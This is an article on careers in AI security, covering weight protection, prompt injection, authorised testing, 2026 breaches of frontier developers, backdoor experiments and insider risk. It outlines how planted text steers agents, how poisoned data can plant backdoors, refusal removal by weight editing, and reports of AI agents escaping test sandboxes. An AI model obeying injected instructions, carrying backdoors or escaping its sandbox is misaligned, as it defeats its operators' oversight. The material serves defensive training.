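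Chaver thinks that people with the skills the field most needs could work on any of the five problems, and that it makes sense to choose by the attacker they worry about most: a rogue AI, a hostile state or terrorists. Background matters more for deciding which part of the technology to work on. For example, she hopes that someone with hardware experience will build security mechanisms for data centres rather than monitoring software for AI developers. A wrong choice shouldn't matter much, because the techniques overlap and people can switch. She thinks the field most lacks mid-career security engineers from AI developers, the largest cloud companies or national security, so an engineer from a hospital or an insurer will probably have to do more to prove their ability.

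### Learning enough to hold a technical conversation

A training cluster is a large group of specialised chips joined by a very fast network. A program called a scheduler assigns machines to each job. Each chip works on part of the problem and exchanges numbers with the others at every step. Chips fail during long runs, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the model's current weights, and restarts from it after a failure. One run can therefore leave many copies of a model in storage. Researchers, testing jobs and backup systems may all be able to read them, so a security engineer should often start by asking for a list of who and what has access.

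Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. Serving software loads the weights onto chips, often in several data centres, and needs a key to decrypt them. It also temporarily stores intermediate results derived from customers' messages, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. An engineer should know which program holds the decryption key and what an intruder who controlled the machine running it could read.

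An agent is a model running in a loop. The model receives a task and a list of tools, and writes a request to use one of them. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Instructions and data reach the model in the same stream of text, so an attacker who can put words into a web page or email that the agent reads may be able to steer it. This is called prompt injection. Experienced engineers will recognise it as the old "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with wide permissions is tricked into using them for somebody who lacks them. Filters catch only some injections, so much of the defence is limiting what the agent can do.

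An engineer could use the syllabus in *Applications open AI Security Bootcamp Singapore*, the call for a seven-day course that ran in April 2026, as a reading list. Infrastructure engineers will already know much of the material from the fourth and sixth days, which cover flaws in the software that gives isolated programs access to Nvidia chips, the design of sandboxes (closed test environments), and the power, networks and physical security of data centres. The second and third days, which cover attacks on image models, backdoors, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and editing a model's weights to remove its refusals, will be mostly new to them.

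The course takes 56 hours over seven days, plus preparatory study. Someone who already knows cloud systems would probably need 60 to 120 hours, or two to three months of evenings. A good test of readiness is to draw the path a model's weights take from the training cluster to the servers that answer customers, mark every person, program and machine that could copy them, and explain why a researcher might object to removing each one's access.

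### Is AI really the easier half?

*Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp*, the call for the first edition in London in August 2025, offered AI researchers and engineers four weeks on the fundamentals of security. The 2026 edition in Singapore gave security professionals one week on AI. The difference in length fits 80,000 Hours' claim, but it is smaller than it looks because the last week in London was an optional project and the Singapore course also came with preparatory study. The Singapore course may also have been shorter because experienced professionals can't take a month off work.

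Holden Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that security is a relatively mature field that people can learn elsewhere and then apply to AI. Some of the work, he said, is getting companies to do things that everyone knows they should do but that are hard in practice. Someone who has spent years getting a bank to do those things has useful experience, even if they know little about neural networks.

Job requirements suggest that conventional security engineers can move into AI security roles that protect systems. Many already have the experience listed in Anthropic's detection and response advert. *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore*, a version of the 2026 call for applications, lists experience with software for building neural networks as a plus but not a requirement.

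The claim that AI is easy to learn is weaker for research. The preferences Anthropic lists for its security research fellows include two about offensive security and two about machine learning (experience with research projects and with the usual software). Chaver also counts people with in-depth experience of machine-learning systems among the field's main shortages, and this shortage would not exist if AI were easy to learn at every depth.

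*We need non-cybersecurity people too*, by a security practitioner, casts some doubt on the other half of the claim, that security is hard to learn. It argues that experienced technologists who aren't security specialists make an enormous difference to security because they can build robust systems, and that people commonly move between technology specialisms. An experienced engineer who runs training clusters may therefore be closer to a security job than 80,000 Hours implies.

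The sources that favour a quick move are also not independent of each other. 80,000 Hours thanks both Chaver and Nitzan Shulman in its acknowledgements. Shulman was the Singapore bootcamp's security lead and is head of cyber security at Heron, which advises security professionals on entering the field. Chaver's post refers readers to Heron and to her own employer's grants. These people know the field well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately.

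### Choosing a way in

Most cloud, identity and detection engineers with experience should probably apply for jobs directly and study in the meantime. The organised programmes help people who need a network, time to study, or research they can show to an employer. The details below come from the organisers' announcements: the Singapore call, Anthropic's advert, Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, and *Heron AI Security Fellowship*. The last is an entry on an opportunities board, with a notice that AI wrote the text.

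| Programme | Length | Money | Who can get in | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore, April 2026 | 7 days plus preparatory study | Course and accommodation free; most participants pay for travel | At least five years of hands-on security; no AI experience needed; 10 to 12 places | None |
| Heron AI Security Fellowship, applications to the turn of 2026 | 4 months, remote, 8 to 30 hours a week | $1,000 to $2,000 per stage completed | Strong security or cryptography background; no AI experience needed | None |
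| Anthropic Fellows, AI security, 2026 | 4 months, full-time | $3,850 a week in the US, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | Fluent Python; right to work in the US, UK or Canada | 25–50% of past fellows got full-time offers |
| Coefficient Giving transition grant | The applicant proposes it | The applicant proposes a budget | Any country and career stage; a plan to reduce global catastrophic risk | Four success stories, no overall rate |

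The bootcamp and the Heron fellowship have closed, and neither seems to have announced another round. Anthropic and Coefficient Giving accept applications continuously.

Heron's fellowship was the easiest to combine with a job, since it took eight hours a week for four months, or about 140 hours. Teams of security professionals worked with expert advisers towards a paper, prototype or technical report. *AI Security Fellowship*, which appears to be a second listing for the same programme, gives AI infrastructure, attacks on models and technical AI governance as project areas. Candidates applied through Apart Research's form, *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, where they chose three projects and shared a sample of their work. The stipend looks more like a token payment than a wage, though the total depended on the number of stages.

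Anthropic's programme pays about $65,000 over four months, but fellows do research, mostly using outside resources such as open-source models. They don't guard Anthropic's weights, so the fellowship is an indirect route to a job protecting them. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for it. The 25–50% figure for offers covers all fellows in previous cohorts, without a separate figure for security fellows. An earlier version of Anthropic's advert gave the share as "over 40%". Someone who resigns from a secure job to take part should assume that the odds of an offer from Anthropic are no better than even, although the company says it has helped many other fellows find work elsewhere.

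Applicants to Coefficient Giving submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV and any academic transcripts. The funder aims to answer within six weeks. One of its examples of a suitable applicant is a software engineer who wants to spend three months studying for security certifications. An experienced security engineer is a less obvious fit, because the funder may turn down people who can get equivalent support elsewhere.

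None of the four recipients the funder profiles came from security. The closest is Alexandra Souly, who worked on cloud automation at Microsoft. She used the grant to take a master's degree in machine learning at University College London, then interned at the University of California, Berkeley, and joined the UK AI Security Institute, where she now works on the red team. Her route took far longer than three months of evening study, and she was moving into research. The funder also chose which recipients to profile, so their experiences may not be typical.

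Contract work is the least documented route. Chaver mentions Amodo Design, a consultancy that builds prototypes to clients' specifications. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* advertised paid work at the London bootcamp for full-time instructors for some weeks in August and for part-time exercise writers before that. Teaching networks or cryptography to AI researchers for a month would be a low-commitment way to meet possible colleagues. Contractors will probably find it harder to work on model weights, since careful developers limit what short-term staff can access.

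### What employers ask for, and how they choose

Job adverts for protective posts tend to specify years of experience. Anthropic looks more for evidence that outsiders can check when selecting for its security fellowship: contributions to open-source projects, bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) and CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). It also wants people who will do the "dirty work" behind good results. Selection includes a reference check, technical assessments and a discussion of research. An excellent identity engineer at a bank may have no such public evidence, because the bank keeps its work confidential.

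Some job adverts ask for both conventional and AI-specific security skills. A job board's summary of an advert for a *Cyber Security Entrepreneur in Residence* lists threat modelling, monitoring, writing production code and building prototype security tools, as well as defending against prompt injection and hardening AI agents. A conventional application-security engineer could already do about half of this, and could practise the rest at home with a test agent.

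80,000 Hours suggests that a good candidate may get hired faster than expected. *New talent is coming to AI safety* is much less encouraging. It draws on 18 interviews with experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven with people who lead organisations or match candidates to jobs. Thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience called the move the most complicated career transition they had made. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job.

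Those professionals came mainly from fields such as technology, policy, law and operations, and the sample leans towards people who responded to an earlier related article. Security engineers are scarcer, so they may do better. But the interviews suggest that learning the material and getting hired are separate problems. Three organisations admitted they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field, and five people on the hiring side described screening questions that tested familiarity with the AI safety community more than professional skill. A commenter on the article with more than 20 years in public health reported hearing from several people that former government staff were too rigid for AI work. Applicants from defence or intelligence may meet the same prejudice, even though Chaver wants more of them.

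Applicants can help employers by describing their past work in terms that apply to AI security. "Managed identity for 40,000 staff" means little to an AI researcher skimming CVs, but "Cut the number of accounts that could read the customer database from 900 to 60 without stopping the analysts' work" describes almost exactly what a developer needs to do with its model weights. Applicants should also prepare for practical tests. One organisation in the interviews found that candidates with impressive operations CVs were "surprisingly underperformant" in trial work.

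### A twelve-week plan for an invented engineer

Suppose an engineer has spent eight years running sign-on and permission systems in the cloud for a bank. She wants a post controlling access to weights at an AI developer, and she can study for ten hours a week without leaving her job. She already knows how to issue short-lived credentials, review access and calm down users who have just lost some. Her gap list has five entries:

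- She has never seen how a training job or a serving system gets permission to read weights.
- She has managed permissions for people and for programs with fixed behaviour, but never for an agent that chooses its own steps.
- She knows little about AI chips or confidential computing.
- Her threat models were about criminals and auditors, never a state.
- All her best work is confidential, so she can't show it to anyone.

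| Weeks | Hours | Work | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Rewrite her CV, apply for three posts, read RAND's list of attack routes | Three applications are out |
| 2–3 | 20 | Train a very small model on rented chips, saving checkpoints | She can name every account and program able to read a checkpoint |
| 4 | 10 | Run an open-weight model as a web service | She can say which program decrypts the weights, and with which key |
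| 5–6 | 20 | Build an agent with access to a test mailbox, attack it with hidden instructions, then cut its permissions | The attack no longer does any damage |
| 7 | 10 | Study chip isolation and confidential computing | She can explain what a machine must prove before it receives a key |
| 8–10 | 30 | Publish a small tool that gives an agent credentials for one task and keeps logs the agent can't edit | A stranger can install it, and her notes list the attacks that still work |
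| 11 | 10 | Write a threat model for an imaginary developer and ask two practitioners to criticise it | She has rewritten it once |
| 12 | 10 | Practise interviews and apply for five more posts | Eight applications are out in total |

The plan takes 120 hours. It leaves out jailbreaking, certifications and the mathematics of neural networks because the job she wants requires none of them. She spends a quarter of the time on the published tool, the only item that gives her something to show. She applies in week 1 because hiring may take months, and she would learn more about her gaps from an early interview than from her own list. If a developer invites her to interview in week 5, she should drop the timetable and prepare for that developer's interview.

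She probably shouldn't spend time applying for a transition grant. She would hear back around week 7, and Coefficient Giving would have little reason to support someone who has a salary and needs only her evenings to prepare. If none of her eight applications leads to an interview, the likely problem is her CV or the lack of anyone to vouch for her, and more study won't fix either. A part-time fellowship would be a better next step. If she gets interviews and fails them, the questions she couldn't answer are her new list of gaps to work on.

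### Starting without security experience

Beginners can't follow this plan, and most programmes for security professionals don't accept them. 80,000 Hours suggests that people early in their careers quickly become experts in one narrow subject, such as a particular method of checking hardware, or join a research fellowship or a leading research group.

MATS, one of the better-known fellowships, lasts ten weeks and pays $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month for computing, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. The organisers welcome technical researchers with no machine-learning experience who can show strong reasoning and research potential. ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes a University of Arizona undergraduate who has done hardware security research and is now studying how to verify a technical detail of inference. University of Warwick's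 *AI Security Safety Bootcamp 2026* charges £3,000 for eight weeks, excluding accommodation and travel, and offers a limited number of full scholarships to exceptional students and early-career researchers.

This route has drawbacks. A narrow specialty can lose its value when the technology changes, and a beginner has no older skills to fall back on. A fellowship lasts a few months and may not lead to a job. It also teaches research, while many jobs protecting model weights require experience running a large system and handling a break-in.

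A junior job in ordinary security, the traditional alternative, can also disappoint. *Information security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its writer's year as a junior at a large consulting company. The writer found some of the paperwork useful but still didn't think it was worth the time. The post acknowledges that this is one person's experience of five projects, though a handful of other consultants agreed. A beginner might do better to become a good cloud or systems engineer first, ideally somewhere that runs large clusters, and move into security later. *We need non-cybersecurity people too* supports this, arguing that an organisation with an IT team and one security specialist is probably safer than one with a security team and no other technologists.

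### Where the move goes wrong

Some people prepare for too long. Most of the professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses, fellowships, conferences and mentoring. Rejections often came with little or no explanation. Taking another course in response is tempting but usually a mistake for someone who can already pass the test of tracing the weights, especially since what they learned about this year's models is going out of date.

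Others take a conventional post with an AI label. Job titles are a poor guide to which posts protect frontier AI. An "AI security engineer" at a retailer may spend the day checking a customer-service chatbot, while an "identity engineer" at a frontier developer may decide who can read the weights. An applicant can ask what the post protects, who would want to steal or sabotage it, and whether the job would exist if the company didn't train models. Chaver's five problems are a useful check on the answers, though, as she acknowledges, her list leaves out plenty of worthwhile work.

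The last common mistake is to join an organisation with nobody to learn from. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues may have no security experience, that managers may not supervise closely, and that whatever a newcomer builds may not get much use. Someone with fifteen years' experience may enjoy the freedom, and can find criticism outside the organisation through Heron's advisers or the meetups in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone with two years' experience could repeat the same errors for a long time before anybody noticed. Before accepting, they should ask who will review their designs and whether that person has handled a serious incident. If nobody will, a job at a bank with a good security team is probably better for now.

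## Learning to combine machine learning with offensive security

An identity engineer can protect model weights without having trained a model, but a smaller group of jobs requires knowing both how developers build models and how attackers break into systems. People in these jobs carry out authorised attacks (offensive security) on the models and on the computers that hold them.

80,000 Hours says this combination is relatively rare even inside frontier AI companies. This is probably because the two fields teach opposite habits. A machine-learning researcher usually cares how a system performs on average, while an attacker needs only one case where it fails. A filter that stops 98% of malicious requests would have an excellent score in many research papers, but someone who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't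 independent, and a good security team would notice the first 20 failed ones, but a researcher who has never defended a live system may not think to track failed attempts.

80,000 Hours also says that most leaders in AI safety have little hands-on security experience, and that some don't notice when their ideas overlap with existing cybersecurity work. A colleague who knows both fields can save them from reinventing that work.

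### What the work involves

Much of the work resembles ordinary penetration testing, in which testers look for a path from a weak point, such as a stolen laptop, to something valuable. Machine-learning knowledge helps them recognise what is valuable, since a tester without it might report a database of staff phone numbers but overlook a folder of model checkpoints. This knowledge also helps them test researchers' own tools. Three people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its sandboxes, and that employees often modified these tools without always testing the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

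Other work concerns weaknesses that ordinary software doesn't have, such as data poisoning. To study this, a researcher might train one small model on clean data and another on the same data plus some documents planted to create a backdoor, then put both through the same safety training. If the hidden trigger still works in the second model, the backdoor has survived. The researcher then gives both models to a colleague who doesn't know which is which and asks them to find the backdoor. The whole experiment has to be repeated several times because even two clean models differ by chance. The security part of the work is to ask who could have planted the documents. An attack that requires control of a tenth of the training data is much less worrying than one that requires a few hundred web pages.

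A chip's timing, power use or memory traffic may also reveal something about the data it is processing, a leak called a side channel. How much a leak matters depends largely on its speed. The weights of a hypothetical 2-terabyte model would take about 228 years to leak at a megabyte an hour, and about 83 days at a gigabyte an hour. Someone who knows machine learning would point out that a model often still works fairly well with its numbers rounded to a quarter of their length, which cuts 83 days to about three weeks. Someone who knows cryptography would add that the key that decrypts the weights may be only 32 bytes long. If the slower leak reached the key, it would take about a tenth of a second to expose. The sensible first step is therefore to move the key into separate hardware.

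Finding a flaw is useful only if somebody fixes it. In August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its product engineers onto a security "sprint". They used the company's coding agent, Codex, to investigate reported flaws, reproduce them in isolated environments and prepare patches for review, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences*. Weaknesses in models are harder to fix, because a poisoned model has no single bad line to delete. The developer may have to filter the training data and train again, or keep the model and limit what it can access.

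### An authorised assignment, from permission to retest

Suppose a developer hires three testers for two weeks to find out whether a contractor's account could reach the checkpoints of an unreleased model. The assignment starts with that question in writing and a list of the systems the testers may access. Someone with the authority to approve the work then signs the permission, without which the testing would be a crime in many countries.

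A developer can't authorise attacks on systems that belong to other companies, such as its cloud provider or the maker of its sales software. Testers need separate permission from those companies. Bug bounty programmes use published rules instead of a contract. OpenAI invites reports from hackers who act in good faith and refers them to its programme's guidelines.

The testers and the developer also agree on limits. In this case, the testers will stop as soon as they can prove access, open no real weights, and phone a named engineer if they find signs of another intruder. If the testers use AI agents, network blocks and narrow credentials should enforce these limits alongside written instructions, since OpenAI's own agents escaped a test environment in July 2026. Each tester keeps a dated log so the developer's detection team can later check which actions it noticed.

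The report might include an entry like this:

| Part of the entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Finding | A contractor's account could read the checkpoint folder of an unreleased model |
| Evidence | The list of file names, and one harmless test file that the developer had planted there |
| Who could use it | 40 contractors, or anyone who took over one of their accounts |
| Did anyone notice? | The system logged the access but raised no alert |
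| Cause | A project group kept its permissions after the project ended |
| Fix | Remove the group, make project permissions expire after 30 days, and add an alert |
| Retest | Repeat the same path three weeks later, then try two similar ones |

The cause is the most important part of this entry, because deleting one group would close the path the testers found but leave any other forgotten groups in place. The retest checks for those groups. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, commenting on a different break-in in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, said that independent verification was "the real measure of remediation". His company sells security testing, but his point holds for a developer that does its own retests.

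### The 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two groups of outside researchers broke into frontier developers in 2026 and reported what they found. One of them, Hacktron (Harsh Jaiswal, Rahul Maini and Mohan Pedhapati), broke into OpenAI in July. The team proposed one code change in an internal repository to prove they had access, then stopped, according to India TV News' *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems*. OpenAI fixed its side in about 14 hours and paid $6,500, which covered only the flaw in its own systems because the bounty programme excluded the third-party forum software where the break-in began.

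People familiar with OpenAI told Mint that the repository held algorithmic secrets. OpenAI told Reuters that its main repository doesn't contain critical details of its models, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls. The value of what Hacktron could have read remains unclear, because Mint's sources are anonymous and OpenAI has an interest in playing down the exposure.

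Cathedral Systems, a startup founded a few months earlier by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, reported its break-in to Anthropic in early October. The news became public later that month. TechRadar says Cathedral's AI agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and Slack messages in less than 12 hours. Inc. Russia, relaying a Washington Post report, says some of the Slack messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

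Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' messages. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral's report, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the vulnerabilities, and it found no sign that anyone else had exploited them.

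Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and of exaggerating the consequences for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Testers need a complete log because a developer that can't tell exactly where they went has to treat the rest of its network as suspect.

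Both stories are weaker evidence that AI now outperforms human hackers than they first seem. Pedhapati compares under three days with Claude to two to three months alone, but three people worked on the real break-in. It therefore took up to nine person-days, against roughly 40 to 65 working days alone, which is still a large saving of four to seven times. The Cathedral comparison is weaker. Cathedral's human researchers failed for several days before its agents succeeded, but Anthropic says the humans were attacking Anthropic's own software and that Cathedral then switched to third-party tools. The result doesn't show how well the same people would have done against the easier target.

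Both groups got in through software from outside suppliers and used AI as a tool. Neither attacked a model or needed to know how to train one. The break-ins are therefore good evidence of demand for people who combine conventional offensive skills with AI agents, but weak evidence of demand for people who can study backdoors. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI startup Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have handled its suppliers better, but called connections to third-party applications an acute problem for the whole industry.

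On 2 November, about a week after the Anthropic break-in became public, OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would help test its defences in its next security sprint. It also raised its maximum bounty for exceptional critical findings to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* had announced an earlier increase in the top payment, from $20,000 to $100,000, in 2025.

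Few people should plan a career around that maximum. If all three Hacktron researchers worked for three days, they earned about $720 each per day from the $6,500 bounty, less than the roughly $1,150 a day implied by the bottom of Anthropic's salary range for a detection engineer. Bounty hunters also earn nothing for weeks of searching that turn up no vulnerabilities. Pedhapati told CBS News that the team also hoped to gain access to a more capable OpenAI cyber model with fewer guardrails. The publicity was probably worth more than the bounty because Hacktron sells software testing.

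### Employers

Internal teams get the closest access to a developer's systems. They can test the real training cluster and see the fixes through, but most of what they learn remains confidential. Anthropic's whole security team had grown to a few dozen people by early 2024, and presumably only a fraction of them were offensive researchers.

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, tests the security of frontier developers from the outside and evaluates their models. A researcher there can compare how different companies handle the same problem, which an internal team can't do. Irregular has published tests of how well frontier models perform offensive-security tasks, and it contributed to the research agenda by Gekker and colleagues that ranked specifications for red-teaming among the field's most cost-effective projects.

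Irregular also has a commercial interest in the scale that most people use to judge developers. Its *Securing AI Model Weights* page names its chief executive, Dan Lahav, as a co-author of the RAND report that defined the five security levels. A strict scale creates work for companies that can assess clients against it. The levels may still be sensible, but a developer shouldn't count Irregular and RAND as independent supporters of more testing. An applicant should ask Irregular how many people it employs, how much of its income comes from its largest client, and whether researchers can publish findings that the client dislikes.

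Cathedral is much newer and has raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation, according to PitchBook figures cited by Inc. Russia. An unnamed senior administration official expressed alarm that such a young company could get in, suggesting that China might not be far behind. The official may be right, but three federal agencies recently signed contracts for Cathedral's cybersecurity services.

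Trail of Bits, an established security consultancy, is a more conventional choice. It put 25 engineers, roughly a fifth of its workforce, on one project in 2026.

University groups usually publish their research. 80,000 Hours names Dawn Song, Florian Tramèr, Yisroel Mirsky and Daniel Kang among the leading researchers. Their groups rarely have access to frontier developers' internal systems, so they tend to work on smaller or open-weight models. Developers fund some of the research. SC Media UK's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payments, Seeks Grant Recipients* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had funded 28 projects, including work on prompt injection and automated defence. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also employ people skilled in both machine learning and offensive security.

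### Coming from security, or from machine learning

Pedhapati came from security, and he and his colleagues have previously hacked Apple, Google, Facebook, Discord and Microsoft Teams. He presents himself as a veteran hacker for whom each new model is "a force multiplier" that speeds up a skill he already had. Jeffrey Ladish, formerly on Anthropic's security team, went further into machine learning, because removing Llama 2's safety training meant changing the model itself.

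Luke Farritor, a co-founder of Cathedral, came to security from machine learning. TechRadar says he is best known for using machine learning to help decipher ancient Roman scrolls, but its brief description doesn't cover how he learned security or how much of it he knows. His co-founders include a former chief data officer at the Pentagon and a former SpaceX employee. A team can combine skills that no single member has, so an employer who can't find one person skilled in both machine learning and security may do better to hire two who will work together.

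| | Starting in security | Starting in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Main strength | Looks for the worst case and knows how to report it | Can train a model, change it and measure the effect |
| Main gap | Running controlled experiments with enough repeats | Networks, operating systems, permissions and how intruders move |
| Good first project | Reproduce a published backdoor result on a small open model | Build a tiny training cluster on rented machines, then review and fix its permissions |
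| Typical mistake | Treats one strange answer as a vulnerability | Tests a defence only against attacks it has already seen |
| Way to show ability | Security bug bounties and published flaws | Papers, open-source tools and safety bug bounties |

People with a machine learning background can start with the program in the last row. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. A researcher who understands how an agent goes wrong can build a track record there without first learning to break into a server.

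80,000 Hours' view that it is easier to move from security into machine learning than the reverse seems right for testing infrastructure and hardware. It's less convincing for poisoning and backdoors, where most of the work is training runs and statistics. A machine-learning researcher may become useful there sooner, provided someone with security experience helps decide which attacks are realistic. Beginners from either background should practise only on their own systems or in a programme that gives them written permission, because an accidental intrusion can rule out a career in the field.

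### What stays scarce when AI finds the flaws

Models keep getting better at finding flaws. Pedhapati estimates that with the models released since July he could repeat the OpenAI break-in in less than a day. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another improvement in November. Reverse engineering, the slow work of figuring out how a finished program operates, also takes less effort now. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that researchers at Intezer used AI agents to rebuild Slack's source code from the shipped program and its documentation, and the result worked well enough for them to add a feature.

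Companies may already be giving less attention to easy findings. SecurityWeek reports that Google is refocusing its bug rewards on complex memory-safety flaws and has temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source programme. A surge in AI-written reports would explain both changes, but Google may have other reasons.

Someone still has to confirm a suspected flaw. ProjectDiscovery found that nearly half of security teams at organisations with at least 5,000 employees close or deprioritise findings without fully verifying them, because they lack time. Its survey may be biased, since ProjectDiscovery sells tools for this problem. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has less commercial interest, and it found that 45% of the IT service providers it surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Those firms aren't AI developers,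 but the figure suggests that finding flaws faster won't help much if fixing them takes as long as before.

Patch the Planet, OpenAI's project to repair open-source software, shows how much human work surrounds an AI-generated finding. *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs* reports that 25 Trail of Bits engineers spent five days on the opening sprint. They had plenty of AI help, since OpenAI was already subsidising its security scanner with 20 trillion tokens. The project aims to check reports, write patches and get them accepted, because volunteer maintainers don't have the time. Both companies benefit if customers believe they need experts as well as models, since Trail of Bits sells expert labour and OpenAI sells models. Still, OpenAI would have had little reason to tie up a fifth of Trail of Bits' staff if its models could have done the job alone.

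Someone also has to take responsibility for each fix. GitHub's agent for fixing old security alerts reruns the project's tests after each change, but a patch can still remove one flaw and introduce another. At an AI developer, a bad patch to the software that serves a model could stop the service or weaken the controls around the weights. An engineer who knows that software well enough to reject a bad patch that looks correct will probably stay valuable for longer than one who only finds bugs.

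Access to the best tools is also scarce, because developers restrict their strongest cyber models. This is partly why Hacktron wanted to impress OpenAI. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months through Daybreak, its programme for trusted security professionals. An independent researcher may struggle to qualify, and could fall behind a less skilled person whose employer qualifies. Anthropic's safeguards have become less of an obstacle. Its Fable 5.2 model blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, although the company says the safeguards are as strong as before.

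Work that combines machine learning with offensive security may be harder to automate than ordinary bug hunting. An exploit either works or doesn't, so an agent can try thousands of times and know when it has succeeded. A researcher looking for a backdoor in a model has no such signal. If 1,000 tests find nothing, the model may be clean, or the trigger may be a phrase the tests didn't include. Until somebody finds a reliable test, people will have to decide which suspicions to pursue and how much to trust a clean result. This gives experienced penetration testers worried about automation a good reason to learn how models are trained, even if the next break-in at an AI developer again starts in third-party forum software.

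## Working on insider risk and counter-intelligence

Unlike the hackers who got into OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, employees already have access. Insider risk is the danger that an employee, contractor or supplier with legitimate access leaks, steals or sabotages, willingly or under pressure. Counter-intelligence is the work of detecting and stopping spying and recruitment by foreign services or competitors. The two overlap because a foreign service may find it easier to recruit an insider than to break in.

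An insider risk team first decides what each staff member can access, then checks people before and after hiring them, watches for warning signs, investigates the few that look serious, and refers the worst cases to lawyers or the police. A team that neglects access controls and vetting will have too many suspects and too little evidence when something goes missing.

### Why a secret in someone's head is harder to guard than a file

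Model weights are large enough that copying them out can set off an alarm, but an algorithmic insight may fit into a few lines of code. Experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on their July 2026 RAND report thought that even the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind most large language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Securing the code also doesn't protect the copies of an insight in documents and people's memories.

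The report lists 44 routes to an insight. Only ten fall into the four categories that most people picture as hacking, while seven involve recruiting, pressuring or fooling people. Six of the 44 are specific to insights and had no entry in RAND's earlier list for weights:

- former employees
- elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
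- planting a camera or microphone inside one
- reading over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

The 20 experts RAND consulted considered human intelligence the most important kind of threat. They also rated former employees as a feasible route for even the weakest class of attacker. These ratings are rough because RAND converted yes-or-no answers into a five-point scale. They are a reasonable guide to what to worry about first, but they don't give the probability of a theft.

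The report then sets out five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Each builds on the level below and on the corresponding protection for weights. The table shows what employees would notice.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What changes for staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Very little beyond ordinary security |
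| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it; leavers go through a set exit procedure; whistleblowers get protection |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | The company screens new hires, labels documents by sensitivity, monitors behaviour and bans personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Leading state services on standard operations | Staff report relationships, follow strict travel rules, work remotely only from approved places and take compulsory holidays |
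| ISL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | The most sensitive insights need cleared staff, with no remote work, limits on travel and living quarters on site |

Compulsory holidays are an old anti-fraud measure. Someone hiding something often has to be present to keep it hidden, and a temporary replacement may notice something wrong.

The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about whether the higher levels are worth the disruption, though both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. A developer may also choose different levels for different assets. If it thought spies were mainly after its weights, it could reasonably protect them to the fourth level and its insights only to the second.

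### Deciding who can reach what

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the infrastructure of its AI supercomputers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one machine. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He moved the material to his personal computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

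Published counts of what the former Google engineer took vary. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives more than 500 files, while Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of about 14,000 pages, few of which contained trade secrets. The counts may measure different things, but a team assessing a theft should expect similar discrepancies and keep a single list of files from the start.

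Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors. The jury still convicted him, but such broad access would be a security weakness, because anyone who can open a document could leak it. An access review therefore starts with a list of everyone who can open each sensitive folder, and the project's leader has to explain why each person needs access.

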